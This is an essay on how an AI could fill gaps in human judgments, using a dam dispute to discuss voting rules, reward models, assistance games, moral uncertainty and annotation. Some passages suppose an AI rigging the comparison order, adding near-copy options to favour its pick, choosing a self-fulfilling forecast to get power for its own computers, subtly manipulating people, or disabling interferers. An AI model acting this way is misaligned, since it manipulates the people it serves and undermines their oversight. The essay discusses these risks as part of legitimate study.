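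Somewhat richer data can help. According to Halpern and colleagues, a single comparison per person cannot distinguish universal indifference from an even split between people with strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can distinguish these cases under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel. But the designer would still have to decide how much one person's strong preference should count against another's.

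### Cycles and irrelevant options

Rules that use only rankings avoid the problem of scales, but Arrow's theorem means that each of them must break at least one of his four conditions. Majority rule can break transitivity. It works in the valley, but suppose the groups ranked three plans like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | dam | mixed scheme | wetland |
| Fishers | wetland | dam | mixed scheme |
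| Town | mixed scheme | wetland | dam |

Two of the three groups would prefer the dam to the mixed scheme, two would prefer the mixed scheme to the wetland, and two would prefer the wetland to the dam. If the AI compared two plans and then compared the winner with the third, the third would always win. The AI could therefore secure any of the three plans by choosing the order of comparison.

Requiring larger majorities reduces the risk of cycles, but near-unanimity does not always remove it. Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, studies a rule that accepts a comparison if all but one person support it and the remaining person does not oppose it. This looks like a harmless way to handle people who cannot judge an option. But suppose the farmers and the fishers score four new plans, and each group is unable to judge one of them:

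| Plan | Farmers | Fishers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | cannot judge |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | cannot judge | 2 |

The farmers prefer plan A to plan B and B to plan C, and the fishers cannot object because they have no view of B. The fishers prefer C to plan D and D to A, and the farmers cannot object because they have no view of D. The preferences therefore form a circle, although nobody opposes any of the four comparisons. Sakamoto proves that such circles can arise in any group of two or more people.

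The Borda count avoids circular rankings, but how it ranks two options can depend on which other options are included. Removing the costlier dam turns the dam's clear win over the mixed scheme into a tie, although no group has changed its mind about either. If someone then added a slightly worse copy of the mixed scheme, the original mixed scheme would win by 9 to 8. An AI that drafts its own options could therefore help its favourite by adding a slightly worse copy of it.

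This matters for language models because standard reward model training amounts to a Borda count in idealised conditions. Training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, so a response scores higher the more often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative, which is what the Borda count measures. Halpern and colleagues derive this for a single prompt, assuming unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any score. They note that this rule favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, though critics object that it may also favour bland ones.

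Near copies are also common in this setting, since a model can express the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble others, so that ten paraphrases do not count as ten options. This can keep the scores stable when someone adds another near copy. But the designer must first decide how to measure similarity, and it is not obvious whether a dam with a fish ladder is a near copy of the original dam or a different plan.

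The survey also covers methods that allow cycles and use a lottery to choose. A maximal lottery is a set of odds that no other set of odds beats on average in majority comparisons. In the three-plan cycle, it gives each plan an equal chance. When one option beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so in the original valley it would pick the dam and give the fishers no protection.

Maximal lotteries have a formal advantage when the AI has only people's noisy choices to go on. Let $\eta$ measure how reliably people choose the response they value more. Halpern and colleagues report that, when $\eta$ is large, the best attainable average utility is at most about $\eta/2$ times the average utility from a maximal lottery. No rule that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller ratio. If the AI always picks the Borda winner, the ratio can be at least about $\eta$. These guarantees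 cover only average utility, which can be high even when a minority suffers large losses.

### Whether winners could compensate losers

Economists have also tried to compare plans without putting everyone's utility on one scale. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed versions of a compensation test, under which a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The dam in the valley might pass this test if the farmers and the town would be willing to pay the fishers enough to cover their losses.

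The test does not require anyone to pay, so the dam would pass even if the farmers kept the money and the fishers lost their livelihood. If the farmers did pay, everyone would prefer the dam with compensation to the status quo, and the deference principle would rank it higher without the test.

The economist Tibor Scitovsky found another flaw in 1941: the test can approve a change and then approve its reversal. Suppose a farmer and a fisher both prefer a crate of vegetables and a crate of fish to two crates of either food. There are two possible projects:

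| Project | Farmer receives | Fisher receives |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigation | 2 crates of vegetables | 1 crate of fish |
| Restocking | 1 crate of vegetables | 2 crates of fish |

A switch from irrigation to restocking passes, because the fisher could give the extra crate of fish to the farmer. The farmer would then have one crate of each food, which is better than two crates of vegetables, and the fisher would be no worse off. A switch back to irrigation also passes, because the farmer could give the extra crate of vegetables to the fisher, who would prefer one crate of each to two crates of fish.

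An AI that used this test could keep switching between the projects forever. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if the reverse change fails the test. This prevents the switching but still leaves the two projects unranked.

### Bargaining with people who want to do harm

People could also bargain over the result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom designed a parliamentary model for a person unsure which moral theory is correct, with delegates representing each theory in an imaginary parliament. Yudkowsky's proposal later applied the model to disagreements between people, with delegates representing individuals. Arbital presents this as a protection for minorities, because delegates can use their limited influence on the issues they care about most, such as cruelty to animals.

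The delegates negotiate as if the vote would be settled by a lottery in which a proposal with 1% of the votes has a 1% chance of winning, although the actual decision does not involve chance. This assumption is meant to make majorities compromise, since a majority that was certain to win would have no reason to listen to anyone else. It means the parliament bargains from a random-dictator baseline, which is the prospect each person would face if a randomly chosen delegate took full control.

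In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg argues that this baseline rewards people who want to hurt others. A few fanatics might sincerely believe that everyone else deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. Their delegates would vote for it, and the other delegates would have to treat it as a real possibility. To remove the risk, most of them would agree to a lesser punishment, and the worse the original threat, the harsher the punishment they would accept. The fanatics don't need to bluff, because they would carry out their threat if they could.

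Yudkowsky accepted the argument in a note added to Arbital in 2023 and illustrated it with a population in which 1% are trolls. Suppose the other 99% agree on a good future worth 1 to each of them. A future with nothing of value is worth 0, and the one the trolls want is worth −100. From the random-dictator baseline, each of the 99% expects

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01.$$

This is worse than getting nothing, so the majority would do better to give the trolls all the world's resources in return for not harming anyone. If the trolls' future were worth −1,000, the expected value would be −9.01, and the majority would even accept a settlement that caused them considerable suffering.

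The same could happen in the valley. Drawing one of the three groups at random would give a two-thirds chance of the dam and a one-third chance of the wetland, with expected scores of 7 for the farmers, 3.67 for the fishers and 7.33 for the town. Now add a 1% chance that a spoiler takes control and poisons the river, which each group scores at −1,000. Every group's expected score falls below zero. Even the fishers score the costlier dam at 0, so all three groups would accept it if the spoiler demanded it.

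Yudkowsky called this more than sufficient reason not to bargain from a random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who could not reliably notice such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement his proposal. The problem is especially worrying because giving everyone a delegate and an equal chance sounds fair.

Removing the element of chance would take away the fanatics' leverage, but as Cederborg points out, it would also let any solid majority, however narrow, do whatever it liked to everyone else. He proposes instead that the AI ignore a preference about a person unless the preference reflects concern for her well-being or she would approve of the AI considering it. The AI would then ignore the fanatics' wish to punish heretics but still count the farmers' wish for a dam, because that wish is about water and not about the fishers.

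This repair deals with the clearest cases of malice. It would not prevent people from pursuing their own interests in ways that greatly harm others, and people would disagree over which preferences are "about" someone. A parent's wish that a grown child stay in the family's religion might come from concern for the child's well-being or from a desire for control. The designer would need some way to settle such disagreements before the bargaining began.

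### Impossibility theorems and the need to act

A more basic worry about aggregation is that no complete ranking may be morally acceptable. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have utility functions in the strict mathematical sense. He relies on theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, can be illustrated with four populations, using invented numbers for how well people's lives go:

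1. 100 people at level 90
2. 100 people at level 91 and a million people at level 1
3. 1,000,100 people at level 2
4. 1,000,100 people at level 3

The second population seems no worse than the first, because the original people are better off and the additional lives are worth living. The third seems at least as good as the second, because it is perfectly equal and nearly everyone is better off. The fourth is better than the third for everyone. It follows that the fourth is better than the first. But many people think that a population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large. These four judgments form a cycle, so a complete and transitive ranking must violate at least one of them.

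Eckersley argues that learning values from people would not avoid this problem, because their judgments contain the same conflicts. A parliament of moral theories would not avoid it either, if it had to produce a complete ranking. He therefore recommends that an AI leave some pairs unranked or assign probabilities to different rankings. He proves that a partial ranking must leave at least two of the conflicting judgments undecided. If the AI assigns probabilities instead, every complete ranking still violates at least one of the $n$ judgments in a circle, so the probabilities of violating each one must add up to at least 1. At least one judgment must therefore have a $1/n$ or greater chance of being violated, which is 25% or more in the example.

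Eckersley also conjectures that moral certainty makes an AI dangerous. An AI that is completely sure how events should unfold has a reason to disable anyone who might interfere, while one that is unsure may be more willing to tolerate them. Uncertainty alone seems a weak safeguard, since an AI could be unsure about population ethics and still be sure that it needs more computers.

Some philosophers resist Eckersley's argument by accepting one of the unwelcome conclusions, for example that a vast population of barely good lives could be better than a small one of excellent lives. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a contested view into an AI. Another reply is that an AI has to act anyway, and Eckersley concedes that knowing how it should act is the largest difficulty for his proposal. He lists several possibilities, none of which he considers ideal: do nothing, ask a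 human, choose at random, treat the undecided options as equally good, look harder for an option that is clearly better, or do research that might break the tie.

An AI can act without a complete ranking, because it can use a tie-breaker for a particular choice without concluding that the chosen option is better. This distinction matters in practice if the tie-breaker is temporary and people can revise it. A valley authority could use a weighted sum this year, publish the weights, and change them after hearing from the fishers. But if an AI used the same weighted sum to break every tie, it would make the same choices as an AI with a complete ranking and violate the same moral judgments.

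## Predicting what people would judge

A weighted sum treats people's disagreements as fixed. But some disagreements might disappear if people knew more or thought for longer, and some gaps exist only because nobody has considered the question. On this view, a gap is mostly missing information, so an AI should estimate the judgment people would reach and act on that estimate.

The view is most convincing when people lack a fact, such as whether fish would return to a restored wetland. Suppose the fishers would score the wetland at 9 if the fish came back and at 3 if they did not, and score the mixed scheme at 5 either way. If the AI has good evidence that the fish have an 80% chance of returning, the wetland's expected score is

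$$0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 3 = 7.8.$$

If the fishers judge risks by expected scores, the AI can predict that they would prefer the wetland, as they would at any chance above one in three. The values in this calculation are all theirs, and the AI supplies only the probability.

Prediction can also help when people have not yet given a judgment. An AI that knows how each group feels about cost, power and fish could reasonably guess how they would react to the engineer's turbines before they hear of the plan. Disagreement, which caused all eight gaps in the valley, is harder to resolve by prediction.

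### Reward models

The reward models that developers use to train language models are predictors of this kind. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response $X$ a score $r(X)$ and assumes that people prefer $X$ to $Y$ with probability

$$P(X \succ Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(X) - r(Y))}}.$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead predicts that the higher-scoring response will win 73% of the time. Training searches for the scores that make people's recorded choices most likely. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions.

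Once every response has a score, the model can rank any pair, including pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose the AI learns that two thirds of people prefer the dam to the mixed scheme, and that two thirds prefer the mixed scheme to the wetland. Each preference has odds of 2 to 1. The formula multiplies these odds, so the model predicts odds of 4 to 1 for the dam over the wetland, meaning that 80% of people would prefer the dam.

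This greatly reduces the amount of data needed. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 responses, but *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calculates that the model needs only 99 independent numbers to cover them. The model can pool information from every comparison that involves a response, whereas a model without such scores must learn each pair separately. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) illustrates this advantage with a toy example.

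The prediction can still be wrong. In the valley, two of the three groups prefer the dam to the wetland, so the true figure is 67%, not the predicted 80%. Adding that comparison to the data would not fix the problem, because no set of scores gives 67% on all three pairs. The best fit predicts about 72% for the dam over the wetland and about 61% on the other two. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves that, in general, scores can reproduce people's choices exactly only if the logarithms of the odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Xing finds that votes in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models, break this rule by more than chance would explain.

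An even split can also make the model's scores inaccurate. People may divide evenly because two responses are close in value, or because they have missed an important difference, as when one response is fluent but subtly misleading. Xing shows that the model treats both cases as a small difference in score, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but C's flaw is easy to notice only beside B. People choose A over B 52% of the time, A over C 52% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time. The majority chooses the better response in every pair. But if people compare each pair equally often, B wins 59% of its comparisons and A only 52%, so the model scores B higher, and more comparisons of the same kind would not correct this.

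People may also split evenly because they want different things, and the model then treats a gap as a near-tie. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation that does not assume human values are literally a single number. That is a fair defence where people have made many comparisons, but gaps often occur where they have made few. Even on ordinary requests, a single score represents varied tastes poorly. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on responses written in different styles for people with different preferences, and the best model was only 49% accurate.

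### Assistance games

A reward model usually gives a single best guess. In an assistance game, the AI also keeps track of how unsure it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human who knows her own utility function and a robot that does not. Both receive the reward that her function assigns to the result. The robot starts with a probability for each function she might have, watches what she does, revises the probabilities and then acts.

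In their example, the human needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, and the robot initially treats every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She can make two items, after which the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that $\theta$ is below one third. Its average estimate of $\theta$ is then one sixth, so it makes 90 staples, which it expects to be worth $90 \times \tfrac{5}{6} = 75$ to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50.

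The human also has a reason to teach the robot. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her, slightly more than one item of each kind. But if the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, its work would be worth 45.9 to her, compared with 50 if it made both kinds, so she should make one of each.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot can learn nothing more, its best policy is to maximise reward under its average estimate. In the example, it acts exactly as it would if it knew that $\theta$ was one sixth. Its uncertainty affects what it tries to learn, but its ranking is still complete when it acts.

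This makes sense when someone knows what she wants and the AI does not. In the valley, each group knows its own ranking, but nobody knows a ranking for the valley as a whole. *The Specification Trap* objects that assuming a utility function is itself a value judgment, presented as a modelling choice. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there are no correct weights to discover, and a robot that divides all its probability among candidate utility functions has ruled out the truth from the start. A person who has to choose between options she cannot compare may also choose differently the next time, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows that this will look like irrationality to the robot.

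### Averaging over candidate rankings

An AI can apply the same averaging to the valley if it treats the three groups' rankings as candidates for the judgment people would reach. It gives each candidate $k$ a credence $c_k$, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and chooses the plan with the highest expected score:

$$V(X) = \sum_k c_k\, u_k(X), \qquad \sum_k c_k = 1.$$

| Credence in the farmers', fishers' and town's rankings | Dam | Mixed scheme | Wetland | Choice |
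|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 | dam |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 4.4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | wetland |

The second row gives the same order as tripling the fishers' scores in a sum, so the credences affect the order as the weights did in that sum. If the farmers' and the town's rankings share the remaining credence equally, the choice changes from the dam to the wetland when credence in the fishers' ranking passes about 47%.

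Credences seem to have an advantage over weights because evidence can support them. But no group in the valley is mistaken about what it wants, so it is unclear what a 60% credence in the fishers' ranking would mean. It could be the chance that everyone would come to share that ranking after more thought. If the groups would never agree, though, the AI has no fact to be uncertain about, and the 60% is only a weight.

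The method comes from work on moral uncertainty, which asks how to act when unsure which ethical theory is right. *Accounting for Context* (2026) sets out the usual framework, in which each theory assigns every action a number for its "choiceworthiness", meaning how strongly the theory favours it. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) weights these numbers by the credence in each theory and uses their sum as a reward for training an AI. It notes that the theories' numbers must be on a common scale, just as people's scores must be before they are added together.

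A theory to which the AI gives very little credence can then decide the outcome. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) examines this problem. Suppose the AI divides 99% of its credence equally among the three groups' rankings and gives the other 1% to a theory on which either dam scores −1,000, because it would destroy a fishery, and every other plan scores 0. The dam's expected score falls from 6.7 to −3.4, so the AI chooses the mixed scheme.

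More basically, gaps can leave the averaging rule undefined. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* acknowledges that the rule requires each theory to provide quantities comparable with those of the others. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) relays a point from the philosopher William MacAskill that if someone has even slight credence in a theory that treats the possible results as incomparable, their options will probably have no expected choiceworthiness. An AI that gave 1% credence to Berlin's view could therefore have no average to use. *Exceeding Expectations* recommends stochastic dominance for such cases, but that principle ranks the dam above the costlier dam without ranking either against the wetland.

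### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes filling the gaps within one person's values before combining them with other people's. In his research programme, the AI does most of the inference about what the person wants, but people must first build in the right assumptions (Future of Life Institute podcast, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, 2019).

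Armstrong starts from partial preferences, such as a wish to be rich rather than poor, which compare two situations that differ in only one respect. The AI would find them partly by asking short hypothetical questions that do not put the person in an unusual state of mind, and would record how strong each preference is. It would then group similar preferences and extend each group to all possible situations. A fear of walking down a particular alley, for example, might become a general aversion to violence and theft. The AI would then put the extended preferences on a common scale, weight them and add them up. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights.

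Suppose a farmer in the valley wants irrigation water and a river where her children can swim. The dam provides all the water and no swimming, and the mixed scheme provides half the water and 80% of the swimming. If she cares twice as much about water as about swimming, the dam gets 2 points and the mixed scheme gets $2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.8$. If she cares about both equally, the dam gets 1 point and the mixed scheme gets 1.3. The AI can use her trade-offs to set these weights, which is better than having a designer choose them, but she may never have thought about how much swimming is worth to her.

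Armstrong acknowledges that the AI would have to construct a person's utility function, because he does not think a finished one exists for it to find. Partial preferences can be combined in several ways, and after working through an example in *Full toy model for preference learning*, he suggested that there might be a cleaner method than his original one. He hopes the choice among them will matter little, because a strong preference such as "don't kill everyone" should survive under any method. That hope is reasonable for catastrophes but less so for the farmer, since a small change in method could reverse her ranking.

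Combining different people's utility functions is a separate step. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong notes that the obvious method, a weighted sum, would count people's wishes about how others behave, including wishes to spread their religion.

### Extending human concepts to new cases

Armstrong's method has to extend preferences far beyond the situations that produced them. Someone may value happy experiences without knowing which physical systems have experiences, and a learning algorithm cannot settle that by grouping similar answers. Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that extending concepts to unfamiliar cases is a large part of what philosophers do, and that advanced AIs will have to do it too.

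His main example is manipulation. Brainwashing clearly counts, but people are less sure about emotional rhetoric. A very capable AI might be able to predict how a person will respond to each way of phrasing a sentence, which no parent, teacher or advertiser can do. To avoid manipulating people, it would need to extend the concept to cases that nobody has judged, and some of these would be too complicated for people to understand.

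Carlsmith doubts that there is always one correct extension. People may still care which one an AI uses, because they want it to reason in ways they would endorse on reflection. He expects advanced AIs to be able to reason this way, but he thinks it is harder to make sure that they do so instead of reasoning in some other way that is equally natural to them.

An AI that waited for people to agree about each new kind of influence could manipulate them in the meantime. This is a strong argument against relying only on existing clear judgments. It shows that AIs need to extend human concepts, but not that people's reflection would lead to one answer.

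### Reflection with more than one end point

Suppose a resident of the town believes three things:

1. It is wrong to sacrifice a community's livelihood for other people's convenience.
2. The dam would sacrifice the fishers' livelihood for other people's convenience.
3. It would be right to build the dam.

These beliefs cannot all be true, and giving up any one of them restores consistency. The resident opposes the dam if she gives up the third, and supports it if she gives up the first or decides that water and power are more than a convenience. Suppose she accepts each belief in turn unless it conflicts with those she has already accepted. She ends up opposing the dam if she considers it last and supporting it if she considers it first, even though the facts and her starting beliefs are the same in both cases.

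Framing can have a similar effect. Carlsmith describes an AI that can tell that a person would give opposite answers about a case depending on how the AI explained it. There is then no single answer that the person would give until someone chooses the explanation.

Philosophers often try to reach a "reflective equilibrium" by adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Different people can reach different equilibria. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, one reader doubts that AIs should use this method. Another points out that philosophical traditions disagree so much that designers seem to have to either impose their own tradition on everyone or have AIs reproduce the disagreement.

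The AI could average over the possible end points, weighting each by its credence. But it would need to know how likely each order of reflection was, and if nobody is actually going to reflect, no order is the real one. A designer could instead choose the order that seems fairest, such as hearing from every group before considering any plan. That may be a good procedure, but people can disagree about it too.

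### Forecasts that change people's judgments

An AI that announces its forecast may help to make it true. Suppose 40% of the valley's residents firmly support the dam, 40% firmly support the wetland, and the remaining 20% trust the AI to tell them what they would conclude after careful thought. Whichever side the AI predicts will win then gets 60%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so requiring accuracy does not determine which one the AI makes. The AI that wants electricity for its own computers could choose the forecast that favors the dam.

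Keeping the forecast secret would avoid this, but then residents could not challenge it before the AI acted. Their later judgments might also adapt to whatever the AI built.

The theory of assistance games does not remove the problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides learning methods for a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly. In the long run, the pair's reward is at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. The guarantee still holds if the human's preferences change between rounds, but only if their sequence is settled before the game begins. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, no such guarantee is possible. In a game with ten possible preferences and nine signals, the adversary can limit the assistant to identifying the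 preference at most half the time on average, although a fixed pair of strategies chosen with hindsight would have succeeded at least 90% of the time. People whom an AI influences are not adversaries, so this worst case is little guide to how serious the problem would be in practice, but the proof does not cover cases where the AI's actions change what people want.

Armstrong recognises that asking a question can create a preference, and that an AI might steer people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. He therefore proposes using the preferences a person has around one particular time as a fixed target. He also expects people to reject any account of their "true" preferences that a machine gives them. He suggests that if the account seemed safe, it might be acceptable for the AI to subtly manipulate them into accepting it. Their agreement would then be poor evidence that the account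 was right.

### Errors that nobody can check

People can check the forecast about the fish by restoring part of the wetland and counting them, but they have no similar test for a forecast of what they would think after ideal reflection. Carlsmith points out that ethics never provides the empirical feedback that lets people grade predictions about weather or technology. Researchers can track how moral opinion changes, but a new consensus could also be mistaken.

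A partial test is to hide some judgments that people have already made and see whether the AI can predict them. An AI that failed would be unfit to fill gaps, but one that succeeded might still be unreliable, because cases on which people have settled views are likely to be easier than those on which they do not.

Searching for the best option makes errors worse. Suppose 1,000 options are equally good, but the AI's estimate of each one has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the option with the highest estimate will appear about 3.2 points better than it is. If the errors are larger for options unlike anything people have judged, the AI will tend to choose those options, where people are least able to correct it.

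Carlsmith thinks such worries can be taken too far. Many philosophical mistakes are not disastrous, and people make them all the time. An AI does not need a perfect theory of honesty to know that it should not lie about its motives or kill people. He suggests first building AIs that avoid these obvious wrongs, then using them to help with subtler questions. This would limit the damage from bad predictions, though he worries that questions about manipulation cannot wait, because people will be talking to capable AIs throughout that work.

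### Abstaining when the candidates disagree

A cautious AI could refuse to act on a prediction unless all its candidate rankings agree. It would then ignore differences that depend on the order of reflection, the framing of a question or the exact credences. In the valley, however, the three candidates are the groups' own rankings, so this rule would produce the unanimity ordering again, with the same eight gaps.

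A lower threshold helps only a little. Suppose the AI has 60% credence in the fishers' ranking and 20% in each of the others, and acts on any comparison with at least 75% support. It can now rank the wetland above the status quo, because the fishers' and the town's rankings agree on that. It still can't rank the other seven pairs, and the dam, the wetland and the mixed scheme remain undominated.

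Prediction can still reduce the number of unresolved cases. If better information would lead all the groups to the same judgment, every candidate ranking will include it, and the AI can act on it before the groups reach it themselves. But where the candidates still disagree, an AI that has to act needs some other way to choose. Carlsmith notes that an unsure AI can often just ask, if people have time to answer and can understand the question.

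## Returning undecided choices to people

When an AI asks people what to do, it may be collecting evidence about a judgment they already hold or would reach, or it may be asking them to make a decision that nobody has made yet. In the second case, the gap in human judgments calls for a choice by someone entitled to make it, which a better calculation cannot replace.

Who is entitled to decide depends on the case. If a choice mainly affects one person, the AI can ask that person. If it affects many people, they can vote or use another public procedure that they accept. Many smaller choices belong to a role or an institution. For example, a reservoir operator has a duty to open the gates in a storm.

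### Committing to an option

Ruth Chang's account of hard choices gives a reason to leave them to the person facing them. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) considers someone choosing between careers in philosophy and law. The two careers are on a par, so the person's reasons do not favour either one.

Chang distinguishes "given" reasons, which come from facts outside a person's will, such as what lawyers earn, from "will-based" reasons, which come from the person's own commitment. When the given reasons leave two options on a par, a person can commit to a feature of one of them, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and so create a new reason to choose it. Philosophy may then be what she has most reason to do. Someone else with the same options could commit to financial security and have most reason to become a lawyer.

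The argument for this has three steps. First, committing to something differs from believing, wanting or intending it, because it involves willing that some feature count as a reason. Second, willing of this kind presupposes that it can succeed, much as stipulating the meaning of a word does. Third, it would be implausible for some independent principle to give people reasons on condition that they tried to create them. Chang concludes that the commitment itself is the source of the reason. The second step looks the weakest, since an activity can presuppose success and still fail, as casting a spell does.

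Chang limits this power by holding that commitments cannot override given reasons, so nobody can create a reason to murder by willing one. A person can withdraw a commitment a moment later. Chang also considers it rational never to make one and to "drift" into a legal career because it is the easiest path.

If Chang is right, even a perfect forecast of what someone will commit to cannot replace the commitment, because committing creates a reason for the choice. An AI that enrolled a student in a philosophy course because it predicted she would commit to philosophy would be acting on a reason that did not yet exist.

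Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, extend this idea to groups. They discuss Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, which the American Civil Liberties Union used to compare members of Congress with arrest photos. The test produced false matches, disproportionately for people of colour. Amazon replied that the test had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for high-risk uses. Dobbe and colleagues want people affected by such a system to be able to challenge choices like this threshold during design, training and use.

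But a person can make a commitment in Chang's sense without anyone else recognizing it. If the farmers commit to the dam and the fishers commit to the wetland, they still have no shared plan for the valley. Groups need something closer to a promise, which depends on other people accepting it.

### What contracts leave out

Courts have long dealt with agreements that leave cases undecided. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses this experience as a model for AI. A complete contract would specify what to do in every circumstance. People can rarely write one because they cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some facts. Even a simple agreement to deliver peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

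In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot ignores it, because the reward covers only boxes. A human worker whose contract pays only for boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that a court might charge her for the damage and that her employer would blame her, so her contract contains an implied term about breakages. They conclude that an AI will also need to draw on norms from outside its reward function.

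In their view, an AI would have to predict what the surrounding community would treat as wrong, rather than rely on a built-in list of norms. For example, people might not care about the vase if the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, unless the vase was sacred to those same patients. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the analogy to language models, whose possible outputs are too numerous for anyone to specify the right reward for each. *Reading the Room* (2026) studies the ability to follow such norms under the name "normative competence".

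Norms can settle choices that people's preferences leave undecided. Suppose that, by long custom in the valley, nobody may destroy a fishery without the fishers' consent. The AI could then reject the dam without weighing electricity against fish, even though two of the three groups rank the dam first.

A court's authority is harder to transfer to an AI. A ruling settles a dispute because the parties are subject to the court, whether or not the ruling matches what they meant. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which proposes using language models to supply missing contract terms, cites an argument that there may be no fact about what the parties intended. If so, a model that predicts the missing clause from the rest of the text does not discover what they intended. The parties would need some other reason to accept its answer, such as having agreed beforehand to use the model.

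Law also has gaps. When no rule covers a case, a court may reason from similar rules or general principles, or it may dismiss the claim, according to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025). Dismissal usually favours whoever wanted no change. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI systems could use judges' methods of interpretation in such cases. They value law mainly because it comes from public institutions that people recognise as legitimate, but they describe compliance with it as a minimum. The law might well permit the dam, the wetland and the mixed scheme, which would leave the choice between them open.

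### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should follow norms suited to its role instead of trying to satisfy preferences as such. A self-driving car, for example, should obey the rules of the road. A good personal assistant should recognise that some choices are hard, help the person make an informed decision, and not pretend to know which option is best.

In the valley, such norms would let an AI that runs a reservoir open the gates in a storm without asking, and let an AI that advises the valley authority estimate what each plan would cost. Neither role includes choosing the plan, so neither AI could build a dam merely because no clear judgment forbids it.

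Someone still has to write the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people a system affects to negotiate them, and expect this to be much easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome. This is plausible, since the farmers and fishers could agree that a reservoir operator must publish water levels even if they disagreed about everything else. Where no agreement exists, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to, but this brings back the difficulties of prediction, because someone must estimate the result of a negotiation that never took place. They also note that people who disagree can often run separate AI systems, but the valley's groups share one river.

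### What an answer counts as

People who answer an AI's questions can be doing quite different things. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles for annotators, the people whose comparisons of responses developers use in training:

- **Extension:** annotators apply the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge.
- **Evidence:** annotators supply information, either about a fact or about what their community believes or prefers.
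- **Authority:** annotators have some right to decide, because they represent the wider population.

What disagreement among annotators means depends on their role. Suppose 60% prefer one response and 40% prefer another. If they are extending the designers' preferences, the minority has probably misunderstood the designers, who may overrule any annotator. If they are giving evidence about a fact, the split suggests uncertainty. If they are giving evidence about the community's preferences, the split is the result to report. If they have the authority to decide, someone still has to work out how to count their votes fairly.

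Coyne finds all of these approaches in practice. The OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Screening annotators for agreement is reasonable for extension, but it would defeat the purpose of a representative panel. Coyne warns that a company could select annotators who share its views, claim that the public decided, and so appear to shift responsibility for the result.

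Coyne thinks that extension or authority can be appropriate, but evidence cannot, when reasonable people persistently disagree about a question and no independent standard settles it. The choice between the dam and the wetland is one such question. A biologist can give evidence about whether the fish would return, but not about whether fish matter more than irrigation. Only authority gives the residents a say. Coyne compares annotators who have this authority to a "mini-legislature". They would need to be a random or representative group, and the developers would have to accept their decisions.

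### Asking the valley

Each group in the valley has a claim to decide. The farmers own land that the wetland would flood, the fishers would lose most from the dam, and the town may have the most residents. The AI will build the dam if it asks only the farmers or only the town, and restore the wetland if it asks only the fishers. A majority vote of the three groups would also lead to the dam.

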